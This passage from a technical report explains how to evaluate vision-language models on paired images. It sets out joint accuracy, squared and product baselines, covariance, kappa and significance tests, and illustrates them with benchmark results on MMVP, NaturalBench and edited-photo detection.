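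In late 2023, GPT-4V got 38.7% of the pairs right. LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7%, about the same as guessing, and the original LLaVA got about 5%. A score so far below chance suggests that the model mostly gave the same answer for both images in a pair. Researchers disagree about whether the CLIP encoder causes such failures, as discussed under "Finding the cause of a shortfall".

Two papers report both single-image and joint accuracy for newer models. The first two rows of the table come from Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *ESC*, and the rest from *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

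| Model | Single-image accuracy | Joint accuracy | Pairs with one right | Pairs with neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.7% | 18.7% | 108 | 14 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.0% | 41.3% | 83 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.3% | 47.3% | 69 | 10 |
| VL-Rethinker | 74.3% | 52.0% | 67 | 5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 52.3% | 20.7% | 95 | 24 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 211 of the 300 questions correctly and got both images right in 71 of the 150 pairs. Those 71 pairs account for 142 of its correct answers. The other 69 came from pairs with one right answer, which leaves 10 pairs with none.

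These models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters where the name gives a size, yet three of them beat GPT-4V's score from 2023. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scores below chance, although it is newer than the other Qwen models. Poor vision is probably not the reason, since it scored 78.5% on *V\**, a test with high-resolution images, close to the 79.6% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model writes out long reasoning, so it may have run out of space before giving an answer, or the scoring program may have misread the reply. A result like this is worth checking against some of the raw replies before concluding anything about vision.

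Researchers still use MMVP, and *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) ran it on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. But scores for the leading commercial models of 2026 are hard to find, so the table gives little information about how well the best current models perform.

A second test, also often called MMVP, requires CLIP-type models to match two images with two captions. It has 135 pairs, with only 15 in each of nine categories, so one pair changes a category score by 6.67 points. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) reports scores of about 15% to 24% on this test, which should not be compared with the scores above.

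### NaturalBench

*NaturalBench* asks two yes-or-no questions about each pair of images, and the correct answer changes with both the image and the question. For example, one photograph might show a sleeping dog and the other a dog standing up. The answer to "Is the dog asleep?" is yes for the first image and no for the second, and the answer to "Is the dog standing?" is no for the first and yes for the second. A model that always says "yes" gets two of the four image-question combinations right, and so does a model that gives the same answer to both questions about an image but a different answer for each image.

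The researchers found similar photographs by searching captioned collections for pairs in which models such as CLIP matched one image with the other's caption. ChatGPT then wrote the questions from the captions, and two people checked every answer. The English part has 7,600 image-question combinations in 1,900 groups of four.

Each group gives three kinds of score. Question accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly for both images, which this report calls joint accuracy. Image accuracy is the share of images for which it answers both questions correctly. Group accuracy is the share of groups for which all four answers are correct.

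| | Question accuracy | Image accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| GPT-4V | 52.5% | 56.1% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 64.4% | 66.4% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5% | 68.8% | 47.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 73.4% | 75.0% | 55.1% |
| People | 94.6% | 95.0% | 92.1% |

GPT-4o was the best model of 2024 on this test. The two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, scored clearly higher but still far below people. Scores for 2026 models are as hard to find as they are for MMVP. Since o3 came out in early 2025, its 55.1% probably understates what current models can do.

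Nearly all of the 55 models tested score lower on question accuracy than on image accuracy. Both scores use the same answers, grouped differently, so the gap can't come from harder items. It arises because models are more likely to repeat an answer when the image changes than when the question changes.

Most of the difficulty comes from the choice of photographs. GPT-4o's group accuracy was 72.5% when the researchers matched photographs at random, but 38.3% on confusable groups from the same collection. For LLaVA-NeXT, a small open model, the figures were 86.0% and 15.9%. Models that handle the format well can therefore still fail when the images are alike. Similarity alone may not explain the whole gap, though, because the search selected pairs on which CLIP-type models made errors.

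### Reporting all four outcomes

Chen and colleagues report all four outcomes for their 1,000 test pairs. Each pair consists of a photograph that shows a checkable fact and a copy with a small edit that makes the fact wrong. In one pair, the edit changes the letters Q-W-E-R on a keyboard to Q-W-F-R. The model sees one image at a time and must call it real or fake, without being told what to check.

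If *a* is the accuracy on the original images, *b* the accuracy on the edited ones and *J* the joint accuracy, the four shares are:

- both right: *J*
- "real" both times: *a* − *J*
- "fake" both times: *b* − *J*
- answers swapped: 1 − *a* − *b* + *J*

The second formula works because *a* covers every pair in which the model got the original right. Subtracting the pairs in which it also got the edited image right leaves those in which it called both images real. CO-SPY, a detector of AI-generated images, has *a* = 91.23%, *b* = 6.38% and *J* = 1.83%. It therefore called both images real in 89.40% of pairs, called both fake in 4.55%, and called the original fake and the edited image real in 4.22%.

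| Model | Both right | "Real" twice | "Fake" twice | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO-SPY | 1.8% | 89.4% | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| AIDE | 2.6% | 84.2% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| UniGenDet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.1% | 78.2% | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.9% | 28.5% | 54.1% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 32.2% | 62.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have almost the same joint accuracy, but Qwen3-VL-8B mostly accepts edited images, while InternVL3.5-8B mostly rejects genuine ones. AIDE, another specialised detector, swapped the two answers five times as often as it got both right, so when it called only one image in a pair fake, that image was usually the genuine one.

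A tester also cannot judge a model by whether *a* and *b* are similar. When Chen and colleagues gave InternVL3.5-8B a web search, the two accuracies came within about 10 points of each other, and joint accuracy was 10.1%. A more elaborate search system using the same model had a gap of about 20 points but a higher joint accuracy, 18.3%.

A model can score low on this test for reasons other than poor vision. CO-SPY was built to detect signs of AI generation, not to check facts. A vision-language model may read the keyboard correctly but fail to check the order of the letters. When Chen and colleagues gave their own system, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, instructions on what to check and the relevant evidence, its joint accuracy rose from 18.5% to 74.9%.

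The exact percentages also need some caution, though the formulas are sound. The test includes 274 pairs that require specialist knowledge. For all but one of the methods, accuracy on the edited images in this group is an even whole number, such as 4%, 28% or 52%, as if it came from 50 images. The accuracies on the original images fit a set of 38. Three runs over 274 pairs would not produce such figures, and the overall results include them.

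Chen and colleagues count unreadable replies as wrong. If a model gets the original right but gives no usable answer for the edited image, the formulas therefore count the pair as two "real" answers, although the model gave only one. Testers can avoid this by counting outcomes directly from the replies and adding a fifth column for pairs missing a usable answer.

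## Calculating the joint accuracy that independence predicts

A model's accuracies on the two sides of the pairs don't determine how often it gets both images right. If it is right about 70% of the emergencies and 70% of the safe scenes, its joint accuracy could be anything from 40%, if its errors all fall in different pairs, to 70%, if they fall in the same ones. Independence predicts 49%. A model can fall short of its squared baseline for two reasons, which a little algebra separates.

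### Joint accuracy as a product plus a covariance

For each pair, let *X* be 1 if the model gets the first image right and 0 if not, and let *Y* be the same for the second image. The average of *X* over all pairs is *a*, and the average of *Y* is *b*. The product *XY* is 1 only when both answers are right, so its average is *J*.

The covariance of *X* and *Y* measures whether success on one image tends to come with success on the other. It is the average of (*X* − *a*)(*Y* − *b*). Multiplying out the brackets and averaging each part gives:

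Cov = *J* − *ab* − *ab* + *ab* = *J* − *ab*

*J* = *ab* + Cov

If correctness on one side is independent of correctness on the other, the covariance is zero and *J* equals *ab*, the product baseline. Because correctness can only be 0 or 1, zero covariance also implies independence. *J* is above *ab* when the covariance is positive and below it when the covariance is negative.

A tester who has counted the four outcomes can also get the covariance directly from their shares:

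Cov = (both right × neither right) − (only first right × only second right)

### Two sources of a shortfall

Many papers report only the mean accuracy, *m*, so the only baseline a reader can calculate is *m*². It is never smaller than *ab*, and the difference depends on how far apart the two accuracies are:

*m*² − *ab* = ((*a* + *b*)/2)² − *ab* = ((*a* − *b*)/2)²

Replacing *ab* with *J* − Cov gives the central identity:

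*m*² − *J* = ((*a* − *b*)/2)² − Cov

The left side of the equation is the shortfall from the squared baseline, which can come from unequal accuracy on the two sides of the pair, from negative covariance, or from both. Using the product baseline removes the part due to unequal accuracy and leaves only the covariance.

Here are three invented results, each for 100 answer-changing pairs of an emergency and a similar safe scene. Mean accuracy is 70% in all three, so the squared baseline is 49%.

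| | Table A | Table B | Table C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 43 | 55 |
| Only first right ("dangerous" twice) | 30 | 52 | 15 |
| Only second right ("safe" twice) | 30 | 2 | 15 |
| Neither right (answers swapped) | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| *a* (emergencies) | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| *b* (safe scenes) | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| *J* | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Product baseline, *ab* | 0.49 | 0.4275 | 0.49 |
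| Covariance | −0.09 | +0.0025 | +0.06 |
| Shortfall from *m*² | 0.09 | 0.06 | −0.06 |

In Table A, the two accuracies are equal, so the whole shortfall of 9 points comes from negative covariance. The model tends to answer "dangerous" in some scenes and "safe" in others. When it gets one image in a pair wrong, it always gets the other right.

The model in Table B leans towards answering "dangerous" for almost all images. The difference in accuracy adds (0.50/2)² = 0.0625 to the shortfall from the squared baseline, and the small positive covariance reduces it by 0.0025, which leaves 0.06. Joint accuracy is 0.0025 above the product baseline.

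Table C has a surplus of 6 points and the highest joint accuracy of the three, but it also has the most reversals. This is because the four shares add up to 1, so *J* = *a* + *b* − 1 + (neither right). With *a* and *b* fixed, each extra pair with both answers right comes with an extra pair with both wrong. A surplus therefore doesn't mean that the model handles every pair well.

Whether 100 pairs are enough to rule out chance is a separate matter, covered under "Testing whether a shortfall is larger than chance".

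### Choosing a baseline

The product baseline can make a useless model look fine. If a model answers "dangerous" to every image, its joint accuracy and its product baseline are both zero, so it shows no shortfall, but it falls 25 points short of the squared baseline. Both baselines are worth reporting when *a* and *b* are available. The squared baseline shows how far single-image accuracy overstates performance on pairs, and the product baseline shows whether correct answers on the two sides tend to occur together, given *a* and *b*.

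The product baseline also depends on which image in each pair counts as the first. In Table B, the first image is always the emergency. If the tester had instead put the emergency first in only half of the pairs, with the errors spread evenly, the counts would be 43/27/27/3. Both accuracies would be 0.70 and the covariance would be −0.06, so the result would look like Table A. The model's answers and its shortfall from *m*² would be the same, but the shortfall would come entirely from covariance instead of unequal accuracy.

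The tester should therefore define the sides by the correct answer wherever possible, with all the emergencies on one side and all the safe scenes on the other. In MMVP, the questions vary from pair to pair, so the sides have no fixed meaning and only the squared baseline makes sense. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 2 points below this baseline and LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 11 points below it.

In Chen and colleagues' test of real and edited photographs, the sides do have a fixed meaning. They report *a*, *b* and *J* for each model and note that joint accuracy is neither the mean nor the product of *a* and *b*, but they don't calculate a baseline. The columns from *m*² onwards are calculated here from their figures. All values are percentages or percentage points, and small mismatches come from rounding.

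| Model | *a* (original) | *b* (edited) | *J* | *m*² | *ab* | Shortfall from *m*² | From unequal accuracy | From covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 37.3 | 62.9 | 8.9 | 25.1 | 23.5 | 16.3 | 1.6 | 14.6 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 93.7 | 17.4 | 16.8 | 30.8 | 16.3 | 14.1 | 14.6 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.0 | 35.8 | 32.2 | 42.8 | 34.0 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 1.8 |

InternVL3.5-8B and MiniMax-M3 have shortfalls of similar size, but for different reasons. MiniMax-M3 resembles Table B. It calls nearly every image real and, given that bias, gets about as many pairs right as independence predicts. InternVL3.5-8B resembles Table A. It leans strongly toward one answer, but which answer varies from pair to pair. Gemini 3.5 Flash is mostly like Table B, with a small negative covariance as well. The earlier doubts about this paper's exact percentages apply here too, so the decimals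 mean little, but the difference between InternVL3.5-8B and MiniMax-M3 is far too large to come from imprecise percentages.

### The limits on joint accuracy

Whatever the covariance, *a* and *b* confine *J* to a range:

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ *J* ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

The upper limit holds because every pair with both images right has the first right and the second right. The lower limit holds because the share of pairs with at least one image right, *a* + *b* − *J*, can't exceed 1. These limits are called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Every value between them is possible because moving pairs between the four outcomes can change *J* without changing *a* or *b*.

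For Tables A and C, the range runs from 0.40 to 0.70, and Table A is at the bottom of it. For Table B, the range is only 0.40 to 0.45, so the squared baseline of 0.49 lies outside it. That model's two accuracies alone are enough to establish that its joint accuracy is at least 4 points below *m*².

This happens whenever *m*² exceeds min(*a*, *b*). In terms of the gap between the two accuracies, the condition is:

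|*a* − *b*| > 2*m*(1 − *m*)

With a mean accuracy of 70%, a gap of more than 42 points between *a* and *b* guarantees a shortfall. With a mean of 90%, a gap of more than 18 points is enough. Both MiniMax-M3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash exceed the limit for their mean accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash gets 35.8% of the edited images right, so its joint accuracy could not have reached its squared baseline of 42.8%, however its errors were distributed across the pairs. In such cases the shortfall provides no information beyond *a* and *b*.

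The lower limit matters too, because it caps the size of a shortfall. If *m* is at least 0.5, the lowest possible *J* is 2*m* − 1, and the largest possible shortfall from the squared baseline is:

*m*² − (2*m* − 1) = (1 − *m*)²

Joint accuracy can fall below the squared baseline by at most 25 points for a model with 50% single-image accuracy, 9 points at 70% and 1 point at 90%. For a model with 90% accuracy, a one-point shortfall therefore means that no two errors fell in the same pair. Raw shortfalls are a poor way to compare models with different accuracies, because a stronger model has less room for a shortfall and will usually have a smaller one.

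Knowing the accuracies for separate categories can narrow the range of possible *J*. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 44 image classifiers on clean and altered versions of the same pictures, calculating the limits within each class of object before adding them up. The same method works for emergencies. Suppose half of the pairs in a test are indoors and half outdoors. Indoors, a model gets 95% of the emergencies and 45% of the safe scenes right, and outdoors the figures are reversed. Over the whole test, *a* and *b* are both 70%, and the general limits allow any *J* from 40% to 70%. But within each half the limits are 40% and 45%, so *J* for the whole test must also lie between 40% and 45%, below the 49% that independence predicts. The tester can therefore tell that the covariance is negative without matching up any pairs.

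### Where the covariance comes from

A simple model of the scores behind the answers shows what makes the covariance positive or negative. Suppose the vision-language model gives each image a score and answers "dangerous" when the score is above zero. For the two images in an answer-changing pair:

score of the emergency = *t* + *d* + noise

score of the safe scene = *t* − *d* + noise

Here *t* is the scene tendency, the part of the score that comes from what the two images share, and *d* is how far the differing detail moves the score in the right direction. A pair is easy when *d* is large. If *d* is negative, the detail moves the score in the wrong direction. The noise is separate for each image.

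Zhou writes the score for a construction scene in much the same way, as an offset, a shift when the worker moves close to the excavator, and a remainder. The main difference is that Zhou uses one average offset for all scenes, while *t* can vary from scene to scene. (What Zhou measured with it comes under "Finding the cause of a shortfall".)

The emergency needs a score above zero and the safe scene needs one below zero. Leaving out the noise, the margin by which the model is right is *d* + *t* for the emergency and *d* − *t* for the safe scene. The tendency helps one image exactly as much as it hurts the other, while an easy detail helps both. Across pairs, the covariance of the two margins is:

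Cov(*d* + *t*, *d* − *t*) = Var(*d*) − Var(*t*)

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity differs from pair to pair. Variation in difficulty pushes the covariance up and variation in tendency pushes it down. The covariance of correctness usually has the same sign as the covariance of the margins, and always does if the margins (with the noise included) follow a two-dimensional bell curve. The average of *t* acts differently. If it is well above zero, the model favours "dangerous" in general, which raises *a* and lowers *b*.

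Some numbers make this concrete. Imagine four kinds of scene, and assume that within each kind the two answers are independent.

| Kind of scene | Chance of being right on the emergency | Chance of being right on the safe scene | Chance of getting both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards "dangerous" | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Leans towards "safe" | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Easy | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Hard | 50% | 50% | 25% |

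A test made up equally of the two leaning kinds has *a* = *b* = 70% and *J* = 45%, a shortfall of 4 points. A test made up equally of easy and hard scenes has the same accuracies and *J* = 53%, a surplus of 4 points. A test with equal parts of all four kinds has *J* = 49%, exactly what independence predicts. A tester who saw only these totals would find no sign of dependence, although half of the scenes lean strongly.

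Real tests nearly always mix easy and hard pairs, so a model with no scene tendencies would therefore score above the product baseline. A model that matches the baseline may have tendencies that the variation in difficulty hides. A shortfall from the baseline is stronger evidence of scene tendencies than its size suggests, because the variation in tendency had to outweigh the variation in difficulty.

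Other fields have the same problem. *Worst-case bias of the independence assumption for functions of two ordinal variables* (2026) deals with methods that grade objects on two criteria and combine the grades as if they were independent. If both criteria are measured in the same trials, anything that affects a whole trial makes the grades rise and fall together, which biases the calculation.

### Answer-preserving pairs need a higher standard

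When both images have the same correct answer, a tendency towards or away from that answer raises or lowers accuracy on both. Tendency and difficulty then both raise the covariance. In the score model, both images in a pair of emergencies have the margin *t* + *d*, so the covariance of the margins is the variance of *t* + *d*, which can't be negative.

A model that completely ignores the irrelevant detail gets both images in a pair right or both wrong. If its accuracy is 70%, its joint accuracy is also 70%, so matching the squared baseline of 49% would be a bad result. The share of pairs with exactly one image right is *a* + *b* − 2*J*, which is 42% when *J* is 49%. On a two-answer question, recolouring a jacket or changing the background would have flipped the model's answer in those 42% of pairs.

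A text-only study shows why *J* should be compared with a baseline and not just with the mean accuracy. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave six GPT and Qwen models puzzles about people standing in a line. Each puzzle lists who is in front of whom and asks a yes/no question about the two people at the ends. A second version reorders the facts and rewords some of them, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", but the correct answer stays the same. They used 200 such pairs for each line length, from 4 to 1,024 people.

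GPT-4.1's mean accuracy fell from 98.3% on the shortest lines to 73.1% on the longest, which had 1,024 people, while its joint accuracy fell from 97.0% to 56.8%. Jiang and Zhai conclude that accuracy understates how much the model gets worse. That is true of the raw numbers, but the squared baseline fell even more, from 96.6% to 53.4%. On the longest lines, GPT-4.1's joint accuracy was 16 points below its mean accuracy but 3.4 points above the squared baseline.

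This still isn't a good result, because a perfectly stable model with the same accuracy would have had a joint accuracy of 73.1%, and GPT-4.1's was much closer to the value that independence predicts. It got exactly one version right in 32.7% of the pairs. Some of this instability would have appeared without any rewording, because the models ran with random sampling. Across all lengths, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to 96.4% of puzzles when asked the identical question twice, and to 87.9% when the second version was reworded.

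A model can have a joint accuracy well above *m*² simply because it tends to give the same answer to every question. If half of the pairs call for "yes" twice and half for "no" twice, a model that always says "no" has a mean and joint accuracy of 50%, double its squared baseline of 25%. On lines of 1,024 people, Qwen3.5-27B had accuracies of 59% and 56% and gave the same answer to both versions in 73% of pairs, which gives a joint accuracy of 44%, about 11 points above *m*². In a related run of the same test, Jiang and Zhai traced this model's high agreement on very long lines to its tendency to answer "no" to both versions.

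At a few lengths, *J* falls slightly below the baseline *m*². For Qwen3.5-27B at 256 people, *J* was 42.5% and *m*² was 43.6%. With 200 pairs, a difference this small could easily be chance, but a result this close to the baseline is already a sign of instability.

In the same data, combining easy and hard items raises the covariance. Over all nine lengths, GPT-4.1's accuracies of 93.1% and 89.8% give a product baseline of 83.6%, and its joint accuracy was 85.4%. Calculating the baseline for each length and then averaging raises it to 84.4%. So about half of the 1.8-point surplus comes from mixing short lines, which GPT-4.1 nearly always got right, with long ones, which it often got wrong. A tester with several kinds of images, such as fires, falls and traffic accidents, should calculate the baseline for each kind as well as for the whole set.

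### Cohen's kappa and error consistency

Cohen's kappa is an older measure of whether two observers agree more than chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from independence. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) applied it to whether answers were correct, rather than to the answers themselves, and called the result *error consistency*. They showed the same pictures to people and to image-recognition networks, and counted two observers as agreeing on a picture if both were right or both were wrong. The networks were highly consistent with each other, but their consistency with people was little better than chance.

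To use kappa on a paired test, treat the two sides as the two observers. The model agrees with itself on a pair when both answers are right or both are wrong:

observed agreement = 1 − *a* − *b* + 2*J*

expected agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = 1 − *a* − *b* + 2*ab*

The difference is 2(*J* − *ab*), or twice the covariance, and so:

κ = 2Cov / (*a* + *b* − 2*ab*)

Kappa is therefore the gap between *J* and the product baseline, rescaled. It is −0.43 for Table A, +0.01 for Table B and +0.29 for Table C. When *a* and *b* are equal, the formula reduces to (*J* − *m*²)/(*m*(1 − *m*)), the ordinary correlation between the two sides. *Diversity Matters* (Tong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses this correlation for a vision-language model's repeated answers to the same question. These are in effect answer-preserving pairs with no difference between the images. The higher the correlation was,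 the less the models gained from answering 16 times and taking the majority vote.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) derives the link between kappa and covariance and explains why raw agreement is a poor substitute. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of items even if their errors are independent. Their accuracies determine the averages but leave the covariance largely undetermined. The paper also compares 45 vision models with people on recognising objects from black silhouettes. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, only four shared people's errors as closely as people share each other's.

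The rescaling helps when comparing models with different accuracies, but kappa's lowest possible value is usually above −1. When both accuracies are 70%, the lowest is −0.43, so Table A's kappa is as low as it can be, although −0.43 looks moderate. When both are 90%, the lowest is about −0.11. Kappa also has the same limitation as the product baseline because it depends only on the covariance. Table B's kappa is 0.01, even though the model called both images dangerous in 52 pairs.

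The sign of kappa also means something different in a paired test. Geirhos and colleagues interpret a positive kappa as indicating similar strategies and a negative one as indicating inverse strategies. A paired test has only one model, so there is no second strategy to compare. On answer-changing pairs, a negative kappa points to a leaning that varies between scenes.

A published kappa can compare either correctness or answers, and readers need to know which. When a question has two possible answers and the correct one differs between the images, the two kappas have opposite signs, because a model that gives the same answer twice is right exactly once. The model in Table A gives the same answer to both images in 60% of pairs, and independence predicts 42%. Kappa for its answers is therefore (0.60 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42), or +0.31, while kappa for its correctness is −0.43.

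Jiang and Zhai report a kappa of 0.30 for GPT-4.1 on the longest lines. They calculate the expected agreement from how often the model says "yes", and warn readers not to interpret kappa's sign as the sign of a covariance of correctness. Using correctness instead gives about 0.17. They also note that the expected agreement depends on whether it is calculated from one overall "yes" rate or two separate rates, and that the difference is half the square of the gap between the two rates. This is the same distinction as the one between the squared and product baselines, applied to answers.

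### Groups of more than two images

Both baselines also work for larger groups, such as contrast sets. If the group has *k* images with accuracies *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, the product baseline is *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₖ. When only the mean accuracy is known, the equivalent of the squared baseline is *m*ᵏ. For a model with 70% accuracy this is 34% for groups of three and 24% for groups of four. The limits extend in the same way:

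max(0, *a*₁ + … + *a*ₖ − (*k* − 1)) ≤ *J* ≤ the smallest accuracy

The "strict accuracy" in *MultiInpaintCOCO* follows the same rule as Winoground's group score, so the model has to make four correct choices. Accuracy can differ a lot between these choices, so the product of the four accuracies is a better baseline than the fourth power of their mean.

*A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (2018) measures consistency over all the examples paired with a sentence, and the number of examples can vary by sentence. When group sizes vary, the baseline should be the average of *m*ᵏ over the groups. Using the average group size instead gives too low a figure. If half the groups have two items and half have four, a model with 70% accuracy has a baseline of 36.5%, while treating every group as having three gives 34.3%.

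That test also shows why chance levels are worth checking in practice. If every sentence had both true and false examples, a baseline that always answered "true" would have a consistency of zero. It scored 3.9% on the development set, because removing some examples had left a few sentences with only true ones.

Variation in difficulty between groups raises *J* further above the baseline when the groups are larger. Suppose half the groups are easy, with a 90% chance of success on each item, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. For pairs, *J* is 53% and the baseline is 49%. For groups of four, *J* is 36% and the baseline is 24%. A group score 1.5 times its baseline may therefore be due only to a mixture of easy and hard groups.

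With three or more images, covariances between pairs no longer determine the joint accuracy. Imagine a model that gets either all three images in a group right or just one of them, with these four outcomes equally likely:

- all three right
- only the first right
- only the second right
- only the third right

Suppose a model gets each of three images right 50% of the time and any two of them both right 25% of the time, so every covariance is zero. It can still get all three right in 25% of groups, twice the 12.5% that independence predicts. If its right and wrong answers were swapped, it would get either none or exactly two right in each group, and the joint accuracy *J* would be zero even though every covariance would still be zero. A tester using groups of three or more images should therefore report how many groups had no right answers, one, two and so on, because no single covariance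 can replace those counts.

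## Testing whether a shortfall is larger than chance

A shortfall measured on 100 pairs can be due to chance. Before checking, a tester has to decide which claim to test: that the two sides differ in accuracy, that correctness on one image depends on correctness on its partner, or that joint accuracy is below the squared baseline. Each claim needs its own test, because one can be true when another is false.

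The examples in this section are Tables A, B and C from the previous section and one real result. On Zhou's 355 excavator pairs, Qwen2.5-VL got both images right in 47 pairs, called both hazardous in 253, called both safe in 45 and swapped the answers in 10. The test results below are calculated from those counts.

### Are the two sides equally accurate?

McNemar's test uses only the pairs with exactly one right answer. A pair with two right answers or none adds the same amount to both accuracies, so it doesn't change the difference between them.

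Let *n*₁ be the number of pairs with only the first image right and *n*₂ the number with only the second right. If the two sides are equally accurate, each of these pairs is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With *n* = *n*₁ + *n*₂ and *k* the smaller of the two counts, the exact test gives:

*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*)] / 2ⁿ

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. The *p*-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. When the two counts are equal, the formula exceeds 1 and the tester reports *p* = 1.

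For larger counts there is an approximation, used for instance in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026):

χ² = (|*n*₁ − *n*₂| − 1)² / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

A value above 3.84 means *p* < 0.05. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) follows the common practice of using the exact test instead when *n* is below 25.

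Which version of the test is used rarely matters. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, simulated five tests for paired results, with 500 items each. All five kept the false-alarm rate within 1.1 percentage points of the intended 5%, and the exact and corrected versions missed slightly more real differences. But the versions can disagree near the threshold. For one pair of models on a public leaderboard, the uncorrected approximation gave *p* = 0.049 and the exact test gave *p* = 0.054.

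In Table B, the one-sided pairs split 52 to 2, which gives a χ² of 44.5, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the imbalance. In Tables A and C, they split evenly.

A clear imbalance can still add little to the shortfall. A 10-point gap between *a* and *b* adds only (0.10/2)², or a quarter of a point. A model can also be unstable when the split is even. When Jiang and Zhai reworded their puzzles, GPT-5-mini got only the original right in 278 pairs and only the reworded version right in 314. The difference isn't significant by McNemar's test, although the model got exactly one version right in a third of all pairs.

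### Is correctness dependent across the pair?

Fisher's exact test keeps the number of right answers on each side fixed and considers every way of matching the two sides up. If *R*₁ of the *N* first images and *R*₂ of the second images are right, the probability that a random matching puts exactly *k* pairs in the "both right" row is:

P(*k*) = C(*R*₁, *k*) × C(*N* − *R*₁, *R*₂ − *k*) / C(*N*, *R*₂)

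In Table A, the model has 70 right answers out of 100 on each side, so *k* can't be lower than 40. It is exactly 40, which happens in only about two random matchings in a million.

A tester can get nearly the same answer by shuffling:

1. Leave the results for the first images where they are.
2. Shuffle the results for the second images among the pairs.
3. Recompute *J*, and repeat 10,000 times.
4. Count the shuffles in which *J* is at least as far from *ab* as the real *J*. Add 1 to that count and divide by 10,001 to get *p*.

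For Table A, the shuffled values of *J* average 49% with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Shuffling takes longer than Fisher's test but is more flexible. If the pairs show several kinds of scene, the tester can shuffle within each kind so that differences in difficulty between kinds don't count as dependence.

To compare two models, *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) uses a shuffle that is easy to confuse with this one, randomly swapping the models' labels on each example. The equivalent here would be to randomly swap the two results within each pair, which tests whether the sides are equally accurate. It can't test for dependence, because a pair with two right answers still has two after the swap.

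For a quick check, the tester can divide the covariance by its approximate standard error under independence:

standard error = √(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)/*N*)

The ratio is a *z*-score, and values beyond ±1.96 correspond to *p* < 0.05. Table A has *z* = −0.09/0.021 = −4.3, which indicates strong negative dependence. Table B has *z* = +0.2, which indicates no detectable dependence, and Table C has *z* = +2.9, which indicates positive dependence.

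### Is joint accuracy below the squared baseline?

The tester can use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. From the *N* pairs, the tester draws *N* at random with replacement, so some pairs can appear more than once, and keeps the results for both images in a pair together. The tester then computes the shortfall, *m*² − *J*, for the new sample, repeats the process 10,000 times, and finds the range that holds the middle 95% of the values. If that range lies entirely above zero, the data support a shortfall.

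A shortcut gives nearly the same range without resampling. Each pair gets a value of 2*m* − 1 if both answers are right, *m* if one is right and 0 if neither is. The standard error of the shortfall is approximately the standard deviation of these values divided by √*N*. In Table A, 40 pairs get 0.4 and 60 get 0.7, so the standard error is 1.5 points. The intervals below use this shortcut.

| | Table A | Table B | Table C | Qwen2.5-VL, excavator pairs |
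|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 355 |
| Only first right / only second right | 30 / 30 | 52 / 2 | 15 / 15 | 253 / 45 |
| McNemar's test, *p* | 1 | < 0.001 | 1 | < 0.001 |
| Covariance | −0.09 | +0.0025 | +0.06 | −0.087 |
| *z* for the covariance | −4.3 | +0.2 | +2.9 | −10.3 |
| Fisher's test, *p* | 0.000002 | 1 | 0.008 | < 0.000001 |
| Shortfall from *m*², in points | 9 | 6 | −6 | 17 |
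| 95% interval | 6 to 12 | 3 to 9 | −10 to −2 | 15 to 19 |

Joint accuracy falls short of the squared baseline in both Table A and Table B, and the other two tests show why. On the excavator pairs, Qwen2.5-VL leans heavily towards answering "hazard", and this leaning also varies between scenes. Each problem accounts for about half of the 17-point shortfall.

The shortcut depends only on how many answers are right in each pair, so it works even when the two sides of a pair have no fixed meaning, as in MMVP. With 150 pairs, the 11-point shortfall of LLaVA-1.5-7B has an interval of 8 to 15 points. The 2-point shortfall of Qwen2.5-VL-7B has an interval of −1 to 5 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

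The bootstrap fails when every pair has the same outcome. The other model that Zhou tested, InternVL3.5, called all 710 images hazardous. Its shortfall is 25 points in every resample, so the interval has no width. The result is still uncertain, because even with no exceptions in 355 independent pairs, the true rate of exceptions could be almost 1%.

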